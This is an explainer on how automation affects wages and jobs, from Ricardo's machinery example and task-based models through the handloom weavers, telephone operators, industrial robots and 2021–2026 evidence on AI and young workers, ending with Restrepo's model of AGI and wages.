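David Ricardo had long believed that labour-saving machines benefited every class, apart from the trouble of moving workers and capital between trades. If machines let stocking-makers produce four times as many stockings, but customers wanted only twice as many, half the stocking-makers would lose their jobs. He reasoned that the owner of the money that had paid them would still want a profit from it, and so would hire them to make something else. Wages would stay the same and stockings would become cheaper.

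By 1821 David Ricardo thought that machinery benefited landlords and capitalists but often harmed workers. He had previously assumed that whenever the income of owners (the "net produce") rose, the total output of goods (the "gross produce") would rise too. Owners live on the net produce, but the number of workers a country can employ depends on the gross produce, which includes the food and clothing that workers receive. A machine could increase the net produce while reducing the gross produce.

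### Ricardo's example

An employer has £20,000, with £7,000 in buildings and tools and £13,000 for wages. Each year his workers produce £15,000 of food and other necessities. That replaces the £13,000 and leaves him £2,000 in profit, which he consumes. One year he has half his workers build a machine.

| | Before | Year the machine is built | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages paid | £13,000 | £13,000 | £5,500 |
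| Food and necessities produced | £15,000 | £7,500 | £7,500 |
| Machine built | none | £7,500 | none |
| Profit | £2,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 |

At the end of that year he has a machine worth £7,500 but only half the usual food and necessities. After taking his £2,000 profit he has £5,500 left for wages, so nearly three-fifths of his workers lose their jobs. From then on the machine and the remaining workers need to produce only £7,500 a year, half the previous output, to cover wages and give him the same profit.

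His profit is the same, so it is not obvious why he would install the machine. Ricardo expected goods to become cheaper, so that the same £2,000 would buy more. In *Ricardo on Machinery*, Freni and Salvadori (2016) rebuilt the example with modern production theory and found a stronger motive. In their version, the machine works only on land of middling quality. The first farmer to install it earns extra profit, and landlords later collect the gain as higher rent.

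To make the numbers work, they had to add assumptions that Ricardo left out. One is that the machine does not change farming on the worst land in use, which determines the rate of profit. They argue that these assumptions isolate the effect and do not show that it is rare.

### The compensation arguments

Karl Marx later used the name "theory of compensation" for the view that machines that put workers out of work also create the means to employ them again. Its defenders relied on several mechanisms, and Ricardo had answers to some of them.

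One argument was that the money saved on wages would hire the same workers elsewhere. In Ricardo's example, the employer has already spent that money on the machine. Building machines also creates work, but in this case the employer's existing workers build the machine, and that work ends after a year.

Another was that customers would want as much cloth as before, so somebody would have to make it. He pointed out that these customers included farmers, who had been buying cloth with food that the clothier passed on to his workers as wages. A clothier with fewer workers needs less food, so the farmers can no longer buy as much of his cloth.

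Ricardo did accept that new saving could make up the loss. Cheaper goods let owners save more out of the same profit, and each year's saving would pay for more workers until the demand for labour was as high as before. He also noted that owners who spend their money on servants employ more people than those who buy furniture. Freni and Salvadori calculate that if landlords buy luxuries made by hand, their rents have to rise from £1,100 to at least £9,350 before total employment recovers.

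Ricardo admitted that he had assumed a sudden invention to make the principle clear. He thought that in practice machines arrive gradually and are funded more by new savings than by money taken from wages. The demand for labour would then keep growing, but more slowly than capital. He opposed discouraging machinery because capital would then move abroad and employ nobody at home.

His friend John Ramsay McCulloch was appalled by the chapter and wrote to him that, if it was right, the laws against the machine-breaking Luddites were a disgrace. In the 1830 edition of his own *Principles of Political Economy*, McCulloch argued that machinery sometimes forces workers to change jobs but usually increases the demand for their labour.

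The case of horses is harder for the compensation argument because higher output does not guarantee that workers gain. A farmer who employs 100 men finds that the food supporting 50 of them could instead feed horses that would raise his output. If he makes the switch, his income and total output rise, but the 50 men lose their livelihood unless the extra output is large enough to support them too.

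### Automation task by task

In Acemoglu and Restrepo's theory of tasks, machines can either raise or lower wages. When machines take over a task, the people who did it compete for the remaining tasks, which pushes wages down (the displacement effect). Production also becomes cheaper, so people can buy more of everything, including what workers still make, which pushes wages up (the productivity effect).

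A small invented economy shows the two effects at work. Its output combines a great many tasks, and an equal share of spending goes to each. Machines do a share *a* of the tasks and people do the rest. There are *k* units of machinery per worker, and one unit does as much of an automated task as one person would. Spread evenly, machines supply *k/a* units of work to each of their tasks, and people supply 1/(1 − *a*) to each of theirs:

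> output per worker = (k/a)^a × (1/(1 − a))^(1 − a)

Because every task receives the same share of spending, workers receive the share 1 − *a* of output:

> wage = (1 − a) × output per worker = (k(1 − a)/a)^a

Suppose the machines' share of tasks rises from 30% to 40%, first in an economy with one unit of machinery per worker and then in one with ten.

| | k = 1, before | k = 1, after | k = 10, before | k = 10, after |
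|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks done by machines | 30% | 40% | 30% | 40% |
| Output per worker | 1.84 | 1.96 | 3.68 | 4.92 |
| Wage | 1.29 | 1.18 | 2.57 | 2.95 |
| Income of machine owners, per worker | 0.55 | 0.78 | 1.10 | 1.97 |
| Labour share | 70% | 60% | 70% | 60% |

In both of these cases, automation lowers the labour share from 70% to 60%. With little machinery, output rises by 6% and the wage falls by 9%, so owners receive the whole gain and part of what workers used to earn. With ten times as much machinery, output rises by a third and the wage by 15%. We therefore cannot tell from a falling labour share alone whether workers are gaining or losing.

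The difference lies in how much cheaper the machine is than the person it replaces. For small changes, with *r* as the yearly cost of a unit of machinery and ln as the natural logarithm, the example gives:

> % change in wage = (ln(wage/r) − 1/(1 − a)) × percentage points of tasks automated

In the wage equation, the logarithm is the productivity effect and the other term is the displacement effect. When machines do 30% of the tasks, automating more of them raises the wage only if a machine costs less than about 24% of what a worker costs. With one unit of machinery per worker, a machine costs 43% as much as a worker, so further automation lowers the wage. With ten units per worker, it costs about 4% as much, and further automation raises the wage.

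An employer, however, will install a machine as soon as it is slightly cheaper than the worker. A machine that costs between 24% and 100% of the worker's pay is therefore profitable to install but bad for wages. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this kind of automation "so-so". A self-service checkout that saves a shop a little money but hardly lowers its prices would be an example. A brilliant machine displaces just as many people, but it lets everyone else's money buy much more.

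New tasks can raise wages again, provided people are good at them. Suppose that in the economy with little machinery, new tasks bring the machines' share back from 40% to 30% and make people 20% more productive. The wage rises to 1.46, above its level before automation. If the new tasks did not make people more productive, output would fall back to 1.84, so firms would have no reason to create them.

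Acemoglu and Restrepo (2017), in *The Race between Man and Machine*, also examined whether new tasks for workers keep up with automation. Automation makes labour cheaper, so inventing further automation becomes less profitable and inventing new tasks for workers becomes more profitable. In their model, this keeps the two kinds of invention in balance as long as capital is not too cheap relative to wages. If capital is cheap enough, machines eventually take over every task.

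### How much capital there is

In the economy with one unit of machinery per worker, automation raises the yearly income from a unit of machinery from 0.55 to 0.78, which gives people a reason to build more. If the stock grows by 26%, the wage returns to its original 1.29. At 3% growth a year, that takes about eight years. If building continues until a unit earns 0.55 again, there are 1.79 units per worker and the wage is 1.48, 15% higher than before automation. The wage loss is temporary, as Ricardo expected when he wrote about new savings.

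The last step depends on how far people will keep investing. In *Robot Arithmetic*, Caselli and Manning (2017) assume that firms compete, that doubling all inputs doubles output and that the interest rate stays constant in the long run. Owners of capital then receive the same return per unit as before, so when a better technology increases output, the extra income has to go to labour.

Caselli and Manning's "Robot Arithmetic" proves that the average real wage rises as long as machines and buildings do not become more expensive relative to consumer goods, a condition that most data support. Even when that condition fails, at least one type of worker gains. If people can move freely between occupations, every type gains, because wages in all occupations rise or fall together.

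Their conclusion depends on the following assumptions:

- *A constant interest rate.* If new technology pushes the rate up permanently, owners take part of the gain and the wage can fall.
- *No other scarce input.* If robots needed a rare mineral, the benefits could go to the owners of its deposits. In Freni and Salvadori's version of Ricardo's example, landlords are in this position.
- *Stable competition.* If a new technology lets firms raise their prices further above cost, wages can fall.
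- *Enough time.* Caselli and Manning compare economies that have fully adjusted, so their results do not cover the years in between, when capital is still catching up.

A rise in the average also leaves room for most workers to lose, if a minority gains a great deal.

In practice the interest rate does not stay fixed. In the model of *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, better AI raises the return on every kind of capital, most of all on AI itself, because firms want more of it. Longer lives lower these returns because people save more for retirement. An ageing country could therefore add machinery faster, which in the worked example shortens the period of lower wages.

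More capital can lower wages, though. Acemoglu (2024), in *Capital and Wages*, confirms that it raises wages if technology stays the same, but plentiful capital can also encourage inventors to automate more. In his simplest example, capital does a share θ of the work and people do the rest. An extra worker always adds 1 − θ to output, however much capital there is, so the wage is 1 − θ. More capital makes a higher θ profitable, which lowers the wage. If θ rises from 0.2 to 0.4, for instance, the wage drops from 0.8 to 0.6.

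The wage can fall even where capital replaces labour less easily than in this example, provided that automation responds strongly enough to a larger stock of capital. But it could not fall in this way if each firm chose its own technology as well as its workforce, and its choices had no side effects on other firms. Capital and wages grew together in the twentieth century, and Acemoglu reconciles his result with this in a larger model where technology also keeps making labour more productive. Wages there rise in the long run, but if a country starts saving more, they can fall at first and may grow more slowly afterwards.

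Automation can also lead to more automation. In the model in *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026), every task that machines do produces data that makes them better at it and later makes other tasks worth automating. When tasks are hard to substitute for one another, wages rise at first and then stagnate, because workers lose tasks just fast enough to cancel the gains from better machines. With capital accumulation, output grows explosively, but wages still stagnate in the long run. When tasks are easier to substitute for one another, machines may never take over some of them, and wages keep growing.

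### Has the labour share been too high for workers' own good?

Workers earn more if output rises by a larger proportion than the labour share falls. Autor and Kausik use this to ask which labour share would give the highest wage. They prove that, in a competitive economy where doubling all inputs doubles output, this share depends only on capital per worker.

In the invented economy, the wage peaks at a lower labour share when there is more machinery per worker. With one unit of machinery per worker, the wage peaks at 1.32, when the labour share is 78%. With ten units, it peaks at 3.18, when the share is 46%. A fall in the labour share from 70% to 60% therefore moves it further from the share that gives the highest wage when each worker has one unit, but closer when each has ten.

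Autor and Kausik then compared the labour share in twelve countries with the level that would give the highest wage, using American data from 1954 to 2019 and figures since 1995 for Japan, the UK and nine EU countries. They found that the share was above that level in all twelve. For the United States, they estimated that cutting the share by 1%, for example from 60% to 59.4%, would raise the average wage by about 2.4%.

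By this estimate, a fall in the labour share averaging 0.1% a year accounts for 16% of American real wage growth. Higher productivity and more capital per worker account for most of the rest. In the other eleven countries the share rose slightly, which by the same method held wage growth back by about 6%.

These estimates assume that new technology or more capital caused the labour share to fall. If it fell because firms gained market power, Autor and Kausik would expect wages to fall directly, with no gain in output to make up for it. Several economists they cite blame market power for part of the decline in the United States. The estimates concern average pay, so pay may still have fallen in particular industries.

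Another problem is that the 16% and the finding about the twelve countries depend on a choice of units, though the theorem does not. In the invented economy a unit of machinery does the work of one person, so "ten units per worker" has a definite meaning. Autor and Kausik instead measure capital in dollars per hour worked, and their formula in effect treats a dollar of capital as able to do what an hour of labour does. The US has roughly $200 of capital per hour worked, which makes automation look extremely profitable. If they had counted capital in thousands of dollars, the ratio would have been 0.2, and the same formula would generally have shown wages falling along with the labour share.

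### Lower wages or fewer jobs

When demand for labour falls, how much of the effect is lower pay and how much is fewer jobs depends on whether pay can fall and how workers respond if it does. An example is an economy with 100 workers and one unit of machinery per worker, where machines again go from doing 30% of tasks to 40% while the amount of machinery stays the same.

| | Wage | People in work | Total output | Income of machine owners |
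|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 1.29 | 100 | 184 | 55 |
| Pay falls until everyone has work | 1.18 | 100 | 196 | 78 |
| Pay falls, and people work 0.5% less for each 1% cut | 1.19 | 96 | 192 | 77 |
| Pay cannot fall | 1.29 | 79 | 171 | 68 |

If everyone will work at any wage, as Caselli and Manning assume, automation can cause unemployment only among workers whose labour has become worthless, and any harm to other workers comes through lower pay. If some people would rather stop working than accept less, employment falls slightly, but those who stop would not count as unemployed because they are not looking for a job at the new wage.

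If a minimum wage, a union agreement or custom keeps pay at its old level, 21 people lose their jobs and keep looking for work. This is technological unemployment in the strict sense, and the other 79 lose nothing. Total output is lower than before automation, but the owners' income is higher and installing the machines is still profitable. Ricardo described this outcome, in which gross produce falls and net produce rises. In his example pay cannot fall, so the whole loss takes the form of lost jobs.

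A 26% increase in the stock of machinery restores the old wage if everyone has kept working, or all 100 jobs if pay could not fall.

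## What happened to workers whose tasks were mechanised?

A machine can cost workers their jobs, cut their pay or leave them better off, and history has examples of each. In most of these cases, the people who already held a job when the machine arrived fared differently from those who would have entered it later.

### The handloom weavers

In 1820 most British cotton weavers still worked at home on hand-powered looms. In 1910 the statistician George Henry Wood published estimates of the industry's workforce.

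| British cotton industry | Handloom weavers | Factory workers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1806 | 184,000 | 90,000 | 274,000 |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 126,000 | 366,000 |
| 1830 | 240,000 | 185,000 | 425,000 |
| 1840 | 123,000 | 262,000 | 385,000 |
| 1850 | 43,000 | 331,000 | 374,000 |

The number of handloom weavers did not fall until after 1830, but their pay had collapsed long before. Wood put average earnings at about 20 shillings a week in 1806, 8 in 1820 and 6 in 1830, and prices fell by much less. The weavers petitioned for a legal minimum wage, and in 1835 Parliament rejected a bill to set their rates. With no wage floor, they kept their work for decades at wages that left many of them destitute.

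The power loom was only one cause of the fall in handloom weavers' earnings. Britain had about 14,000 power looms in 1820, too few to explain a fall of more than half. Plain weaving was quick to learn, and cheap yarn from spinning machines had earlier raised weavers' earnings and drawn in newcomers. Discharged soldiers and Irish migrants joined them after the Napoleonic Wars. Robert Allen argued in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (2018) that weavers' earlier high earnings had also given inventors a reason to perfect the power loom. By 1850 Britain had about 250,000 power looms, and most of the handloom jobs had gone.

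Between 1830 and 1850 the factories added 146,000 workers while handweaving lost 197,000. Few of the weavers took factory jobs, because mill owners mostly hired women and young people. The economic historian John Lyons (1989) found that weaving families in Lancashire coped largely by sending their children to work in the mills while the parents kept weaving by hand.

### Engels' pause

It is harder to say whether British workers in general also lost out. By Allen's estimates, output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Allen named this period "Engels' pause" in a 2009 paper, after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of Manchester's workers in 1845. From 1840 to 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%.

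Allen's explanation is that the new machinery made capital scarce. The rate of profit doubled, and owners reinvested much of their profit until there was enough capital per worker for wages to grow along with output. The same slow recovery follows automation in the task model, though in this case it took about two generations.

The 12% figure depends on which price index is used. In *Pessimism Perpetuated* (1998), Charles Feinstein found that the average working-class family's standard of living improved by less than 15% between the 1780s and the 1850s. Gregory Clark (2005) built a new index of builders' wages and living costs and found that real wages grew considerably faster. Allen replied that this faster growth came from errors in Clark's price data.

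Nicholas Crafts (2022) raised a different objection in *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution*. Workers spent most of their money on food and rent, but they increasingly made cloth and iron, which became much cheaper, so a wage could buy a lot more cloth but little more bread. Employers care about the wage relative to the price of what they sell, and by that measure pay roughly kept up with output per worker. Crafts found that the labour share changed little. If he is right, living standards stagnated because productivity grew slowly and food stayed expensive, not because machine owners took the workers' share.

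The dispute concerns averages. Handloom weavers lost heavily on anyone's figures.

### Telephone operators

The power loom's effect is hard to isolate because war, migration and population growth were changing wages at the same time. The American telephone system allows a cleaner comparison. Operators once connected every call by plugging wires into a switchboard. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T went city by city, replacing most local operators with mechanical switches and dial telephones in exchanges serving over half the network. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used the company's archives and thousands of newspaper articles to date each changeover.

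They focused on 2,846 cities with at most 100,000 people, 261 of which had changed over to dial service by 1940. National events such as the Depression affected cities with and without dial service. If young women's employment changed in a city just after its changeover, but not in similar cities that still had operators, dial service is the likely cause. Before the changeovers, employment, marriage and schooling had followed similar trends in both groups of cities.

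The number of women aged 16 to 25 working as operators immediately fell by 50 to 80%. Only about 2% of working women that age were operators at any one time, but turnover was so high that the change may have eliminated a first job for 10 to 15% of the age groups that relied on it most.

To follow the women who lost these jobs, Feigenbaum and Gross had to find them in the census ten years later, when many had married and changed their names. They did this using family trees that members of the public had posted on a genealogy website. They then compared the operators with working women of the same age, race, marital status and neighbourhood, and with operators in cities that had not mechanised.

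Operators in the cities with dial service were less likely to have the same job ten years later and less likely to be working at all. Those still working were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations. Some found other jobs in the telephone industry, while others, especially older women, left the workforce. The effect was limited because many young women at the time stopped working anyway when they had children. The loss was greatest for operators who had wanted a career at the switchboard.

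Women who reached working age after the changeover did much better. They were as likely to have jobs as young women had been before it. Many became typists and secretaries, and some took lower-paid work such as serving food. Feigenbaum and Gross found no sign that wages in these cities had settled at a lower level, although wage records from the period are sparse.

Most of the growth in secretarial work was in industries that had not employed secretaries before. Feigenbaum and Gross think employers found new work for young women once these women became easier to hire, as Acemoglu and Restrepo's theory predicts. This worked less well in cities that depended on manufacturing and in places where the Depression had reduced demand. The switches raised productivity only slightly, so the new jobs did not come from a much richer economy.

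The telephone operators are an encouraging but limited precedent. The machine took over one task in an occupation that employed a small share of workers, and demand for office staff was growing at the time. A technology that affected typists, secretaries and operators together would have left young women with fewer other jobs to move into.

### Industrial robots

Acemoglu and Restrepo applied a similar comparison to robots in *Robots and Jobs* (2020). They divided the United States into 722 commuting zones, areas where people both live and work, and estimated how exposed each one was to robots between 1990 and 2007. A zone was highly exposed if it had many workers in industries that were adopting robots quickly. They used the speed at which the same industries had adopted robots in Europe, to avoid picking up influences specific to the United States.

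One more robot per thousand workers lowered a zone's share of people in work by 0.39 percentage points and its wages by 0.77%, compared with other zones. People in other areas gain from the cheaper goods, which offsets part of this loss. Allowing for that, Acemoglu and Restrepo put the national losses at 0.2 percentage points and 0.42%. The country added about one robot per thousand workers over the period, which implies roughly 400,000 fewer jobs. That is a small share of American employment, but the losses fell heavily on places that made cars.

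Germany went from about 2 robots per thousand workers in 1994 to 7.6 in 2014, when the United States had 1.6. Wolfgang Dauth, Sebastian Findeisen, Jens Suedekum and Nicole Woessner studied German local labour markets over those twenty years in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021). In an earlier version they estimated that each robot removed about two manufacturing jobs, or 275,000 in all, close to a quarter of the decline in German manufacturing employment. But service jobs in the same areas grew enough to make up for the whole loss.

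German factory workers also tended to stay employed. Robots made people who already worked in an affected plant more likely to stay with their employer, often in a different and better job. The factories reduced their workforces by hiring fewer young people, and many young people went to university instead of starting an apprenticeship.

Several differences could explain the two countries' diverging results. German unions and works councils often accepted restrained pay in return for job security, and German law makes dismissal harder. German carmakers and machine builders were also winning export orders, so they could find other work for employees whose tasks robots had taken over. Workers who keep their wages go on spending in local shops and restaurants, whereas in the American zones the losses spread from factories to local services. These explanations are plausible, but comparing two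 countries cannot show how much each matters.

Both results are specific to the years they cover. Jong Hyun Chung and Yong Suk Lee (2023) extended the American estimates to 2016 and found that the effect of robots on local jobs and wages was negative at first but became positive in later years. Daisuke Adachi, Daiji Kawaguchi and Yukiko Saito (2024) found that robots had increased employment in Japan, where cheaper robots helped manufacturers to expand. In the Netherlands, Acemoglu, Hans Koster and Ceren Ozgen (2023) followed individual workers at firms that adopted robots. Workers whose tasks the robots could do lost earnings and were less likely to be in work, while their colleagues gained.

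### Young Americans in jobs exposed to AI

The best-known evidence on AI and jobs comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American firms. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) tracked between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with, and compared employment across the groups since ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

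They found no general loss of jobs. Employment grew by about 6% in the whole sample and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Workers aged 22 to 25 were the exception. Between 2022 and 2026, their numbers fell by 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by 10% in the other three. This left 19% fewer young workers in exposed jobs than if their numbers there had also grown by 10%. The shortfall had been 15% in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap.

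Employment of young workers fell mainly because firms hired fewer of them. Workers left or lost exposed jobs no more often than before, and base pay hardly changed. The pattern resembles the German factories more than the telephone exchanges, because people already in work are mostly keeping their jobs while newcomers find fewer openings. The declines were greatest in occupations where people had Anthropic's AI model Claude do tasks for them. Employment of young workers did not fall in the same way where people worked on tasks together with Claude.

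Fortune reports that Google economists blamed the gap on higher interest rates. Other critics blamed overhiring by technology firms or remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested these explanations and found that the gap remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations. It barely changes when they account for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, though their measure of sensitivity works best for industries that make goods. Accounting for remote work does not remove the gap in the payroll data either. However, Lambert and Schindler, who used online professional profiles and job advertisements, found that remote work accounts for much of the link with AI.

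Three other problems are harder to set aside:

- *Education.* Between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, the gap in young people's employment growth is 18 percentage points. It shrinks to 9 when the comparison allows for the share of college graduates in each occupation. If AI is best at what people learn in college, this correction removes part of AI's real effect. If something else has gone wrong for graduates, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, the smaller number is closer to the truth.
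- *Earlier trends.* Exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic and were already falling back before ChatGPT. By late 2022 they had returned to their position of 2018–19, however, and they have since dropped about 17 points below it, which a simple return to normal would not explain.
- *The sample.* ADP's clients in the study are larger than the average firm. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services, and differ most in education, health and public administration.

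The estimates that compare occupations within the same firm have also become less stable since Brynjolfsson and colleagues improved their data, and the researchers now present the simpler comparison first. They describe all of these results as descriptive and do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap.

Unemployment surveys show less of an effect than the payroll study. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) examined June to August 2026, when a new class of graduates was looking for work. Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump compared with earlier summers, nor did it rise significantly compared with older graduates or young people without a degree. Including people who wanted a job but were not looking for one made the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but it still had not risen significantly. The survey reaches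 few people in any narrow group, so it could miss a moderate effect. It also does not count graduates who took jobs in less exposed occupations as unemployed, although they contribute to the gap in the payroll study.

### Danish workplaces that adopted chatbots

The payroll study measures what AI could do in an occupation, not whether a firm uses it. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) asked about actual use in a late 2024 survey of 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces. The workers were in eleven exposed occupations, such as software development, customer support and teaching. Humlum and Vestergaard linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, and compared how chatbot users and non-users had fared since November 2022.

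Chatbot users earned more than similar colleagues, by about 9% where the employer encouraged chatbots and 4% where it did not. But they already earned more before chatbots existed. After chatbots arrived, their earnings and hours changed no differently from those of non-users, and the estimates rule out an average effect larger than 2% in either direction. This was true even of people who used chatbots daily or said they saved more than an hour a day.

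Employment of young workers in occupations exposed to AI also declined in Denmark, but workplaces that encouraged chatbots did not reduce their share of young workers more than other workplaces did. About 43% of workplaces encouraged chatbots. Even if each of these had cut its share by a third of a percentage point, the most the margin of error allows, this would explain only 0.14 points of a decline of about 0.6 points. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that the wider economy, or firms that stopped hiring in anticipation of AI, could account for the rest.

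Workers seem to have spent the time they saved on other work. Of the chatbot users, 85% said they used it for other tasks, and some had entirely new tasks, such as checking what the AI had written. Users were also more likely to have changed occupation. Those who did had earnings growth 12 percentage points higher than other Danish workers, but there were too few of them to raise the average.

These results are strong evidence about chatbots up to December 2024, when the records end, but weak evidence about AI agents that carry out long tasks on their own, which became common later. Because the method compares users with non-users, it would also miss any harm that AI did to both alike. Humlum and Vestergaard think such harm was small, partly because 99.5% of non-users reported no effect on their earnings.

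### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026 (Lichtenberg 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). American employers lay off or dismiss roughly 1.7 million people in an ordinary month, so the total for three and a half years equals less than four days of normal job losses.

The count could be too low, because it leaves out firms that stop hiring or do not replace people who leave, and the payroll study suggests that most of the change has happened there. It could also be too high, because a company that hired too many people or is losing customers may prefer to tell investors that it is adopting AI. Some firms also cut staff to pay for AI, not because AI can do the work. Andy Challenger, whose firm tracks announced job cuts, said that whether or not individual jobs are being replaced by AI,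 "the money for those roles is".

Challenger's firm recorded 38,579 job cuts that employers blamed on AI in May 2026, and 1,265 in October. The drop does not mean AI became less able to replace people, because the monthly numbers depend on a few large announcements and on the reasons executives choose to give.

Goldman's economists also used changes in industries' employment to estimate AI's net effect, which by June 2026 they put at about 11,000 fewer jobs a month in affected industries. That would be 132,000 a year, or less than 0.1% of the American workforce. However, they found that construction jobs linked to data centres, which last only until the building work is finished, were 319,000 above the usual trend.

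Workers who do lose their jobs may suffer badly, as the telephone operators did. Goldman's research on displaced workers found that those aged 35 and over were hit hardest, and that finding a new job took about five weeks longer, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*. This is compatible with the payroll study, in which older workers as a group have not lost ground, because few older workers lose their jobs, though those who do have more to lose.

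### Why the national figures are calm

*US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that American unemployment fell from 4.1% in October 2026 to 4.0% in November, even though employers cut 6,000 jobs, because about 178,000 people left the workforce. The workforce had shrunk by a million over the year. One economist took the figures as a sign of full employment, in which firms cannot find people to hire. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, suggest instead that AI may be slowing hiring without raising unemployment.

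The Budget Lab at Yale University tests whether AI is replacing people on a large scale by checking whether the most exposed occupations are losing workers to others. Its joint analysis with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, found that the labour market was broadly stable in the first 33 months after ChatGPT's release, Brookings reported. In October 2026 the lab still found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). The lab's test can detect large shifts between occupations, but not firms hiring fewer junior workers while keeping senior ones.

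Stable totals are consistent with AI having little effect on jobs or a large effect on a small group. In the payroll data, exposed occupations employed about 57% of workers aged 22 to 25 in 2022. A 19% shortfall in those occupations is about 12 missing jobs for every 100 workers of that age. But that age group makes up less than a tenth of the sample, so the shortfall is at most about 1.2 jobs per 100 workers of all ages. Some of the people who would have filled those jobs have found other work, and others are studying or have stopped looking, so unemployment might hardly have moved even if AI had caused the whole gap.

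Employment can also stay high in the early years of a technology. The number of handloom weavers was at its peak in 1820, when power looms had been in operation for years, and the warning sign was their falling pay. In late 2026, only 25% of American workplaces used AI, by the Census Bureau's count, and another 28% expected to within six months. Base pay has held up, but the hiring of young people has weakened.

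More data should help to tell the explanations apart. If AI is holding back young workers, the gap should keep widening as more firms adopt it, and should be larger at firms that use AI heavily than at similar firms that do not. If the main cause is a general reluctance to hire, the gap should narrow once employers start recruiting again.

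## What if machines could do all the work?

Power looms, switchboards and chatbots took over some tasks and left the rest to people. If machines could do every task, the number of workers needed to supply everyone would fall to zero, and the supply claim would hold without exception. Restrepo's model of what would then happen to jobs and pay is a thought experiment. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek write in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"* that they asked each contributor to their conference to assume that extremely capable AI exists and to think through the consequences.

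### Labour plus compute

Restrepo treats AGI as a recipe for turning compute into work. For each kind of work, some finite amount of compute replaces one hour of a person's labour, so people's work and machines' work add up:

> work done = hours of human labour + (compute used ÷ compute that replaces one hour)

If replacing an hour of bookkeeping takes 10 units of compute, then 40 hours of labour and 600 units of compute produce as much bookkeeping as 100 hours of labour. For physical work such as bricklaying, "compute" also covers the energy that robots use. Restrepo even includes work that seems to need a human touch. A machine therapist may lack empathy, but with enough compute it could be on call at any hour and never tire. Restrepo asks whether patients would still insist on a person. Compute is limited at any moment but grows without end.

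The model then divides work into two kinds. The economy can't keep growing without *bottleneck work*. If its amount stays fixed while everything else expands, its value rises without limit. Restrepo suggests food, shelter, energy, science and national security as examples. *Supplementary work* can stay fixed while the economy grows, and its value stays within bounds. This might include crafts, hospitality, design, the work of judges and academic economics.

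Machines end up doing at least part of every kind of bottleneck work. If they did everything except farming, the output of everything else would rise as compute grew while the harvest stayed the same, so an extra hour of farm work would become more and more valuable. But replacing that hour always takes the same amount of compute, so at some point it would be worth using some compute for farming. Supplementary work may never become valuable enough for this, and only people may do some of it.

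Once machines share in all the bottleneck work, an hour of labour is worth the same as the compute that would replace it. In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, this gives:

> output = A × (machine compute + human compute)

Here A is the output of one unit of compute. Human compute is the amount needed to replace everybody's labour if each person did the work that saves the most compute. An hour's wage is A times the compute needed to replace that hour of work. If a unit of compute makes goods worth $1, and replacing an hour of nursing takes 50 units, nurses earn $50 an hour however many machines there are. People in supplementary jobs, however, earn less than it would cost to replace them, because otherwise firms would automate those jobs too. Such jobs may be secure, but their pay grows more slowly than the economy.

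In the table, A and human compute both equal 1, and only the amount of machine compute changes.

| Machine compute | Output | Total wages | Labour share | Fall in output if half the workers stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 50% | 25% |
| 9 | 10 | 1 | 10% | 5% |
| 99 | 100 | 1 | 1% | 0.5% |

The wage is the same in every row. The last column explains the title of Restrepo's chapter, *We Won't be Missed*. If half of all workers stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in the last row the loss would be barely noticeable.

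By Restrepo's figures, the world is not yet close to the first row. Restrepo puts all the world's computers at about 10²¹ operations per second, based on a 2023 estimate, and a human brain at between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸. If replacing a person takes as much compute as a brain, eight billion people are equivalent to at least 8,000 times the compute of all those computers. Machine compute would have to double 13 times to match that of eight billion people, or 23 times on the highest estimate for the brain, and then double almost seven more times to reach the last row.

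If better algorithms cut the compute needed for every kind of work to a tenth, wages would stay the same, because each worker would save a tenth as much compute but each unit of compute would produce ten times more. If they did this only for bookkeeping, bookkeepers who could do nothing else would lose almost nine-tenths of their pay.

### Would workers be better off?

Restrepo also proves that workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before AGI. The proof assumes constant returns to scale, meaning that a hundredth of the inputs produces a hundredth of the output. If one percent of workers, with the usual mix of skills, moved to a zone without AGI and worked in the old way, they would produce as much per person as before. If average wages elsewhere had fallen below the old level, the move would raise total output. But a competitive economy already puts workers where they produce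 most, so no such gain is possible, and average wages must be at least as high as before.

People with particular skills can still lose out, especially if AGI arrives suddenly. When a shortage of compute limits automation, firms automate gradually and total wages rise throughout. When firms have plenty of compute and are waiting for better algorithms, machines can suddenly become able to do the last task that only workers in a given occupation could do. Until then those workers earn a premium because the economy badly needs that task, but afterwards they earn only what it costs to have machines do it.

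In *Discussion*, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) call the gain to workers "much less assured". Restrepo starts from an economy with no compute, whereas today's workers already use a great deal of it. Moving from partial to full automation could lower their pay, as automation has done before when it took over the most expert part of a job. Restrepo also assumes that employers pay workers what they add to output, which might not hold if the owners of AI gained overwhelming political power.

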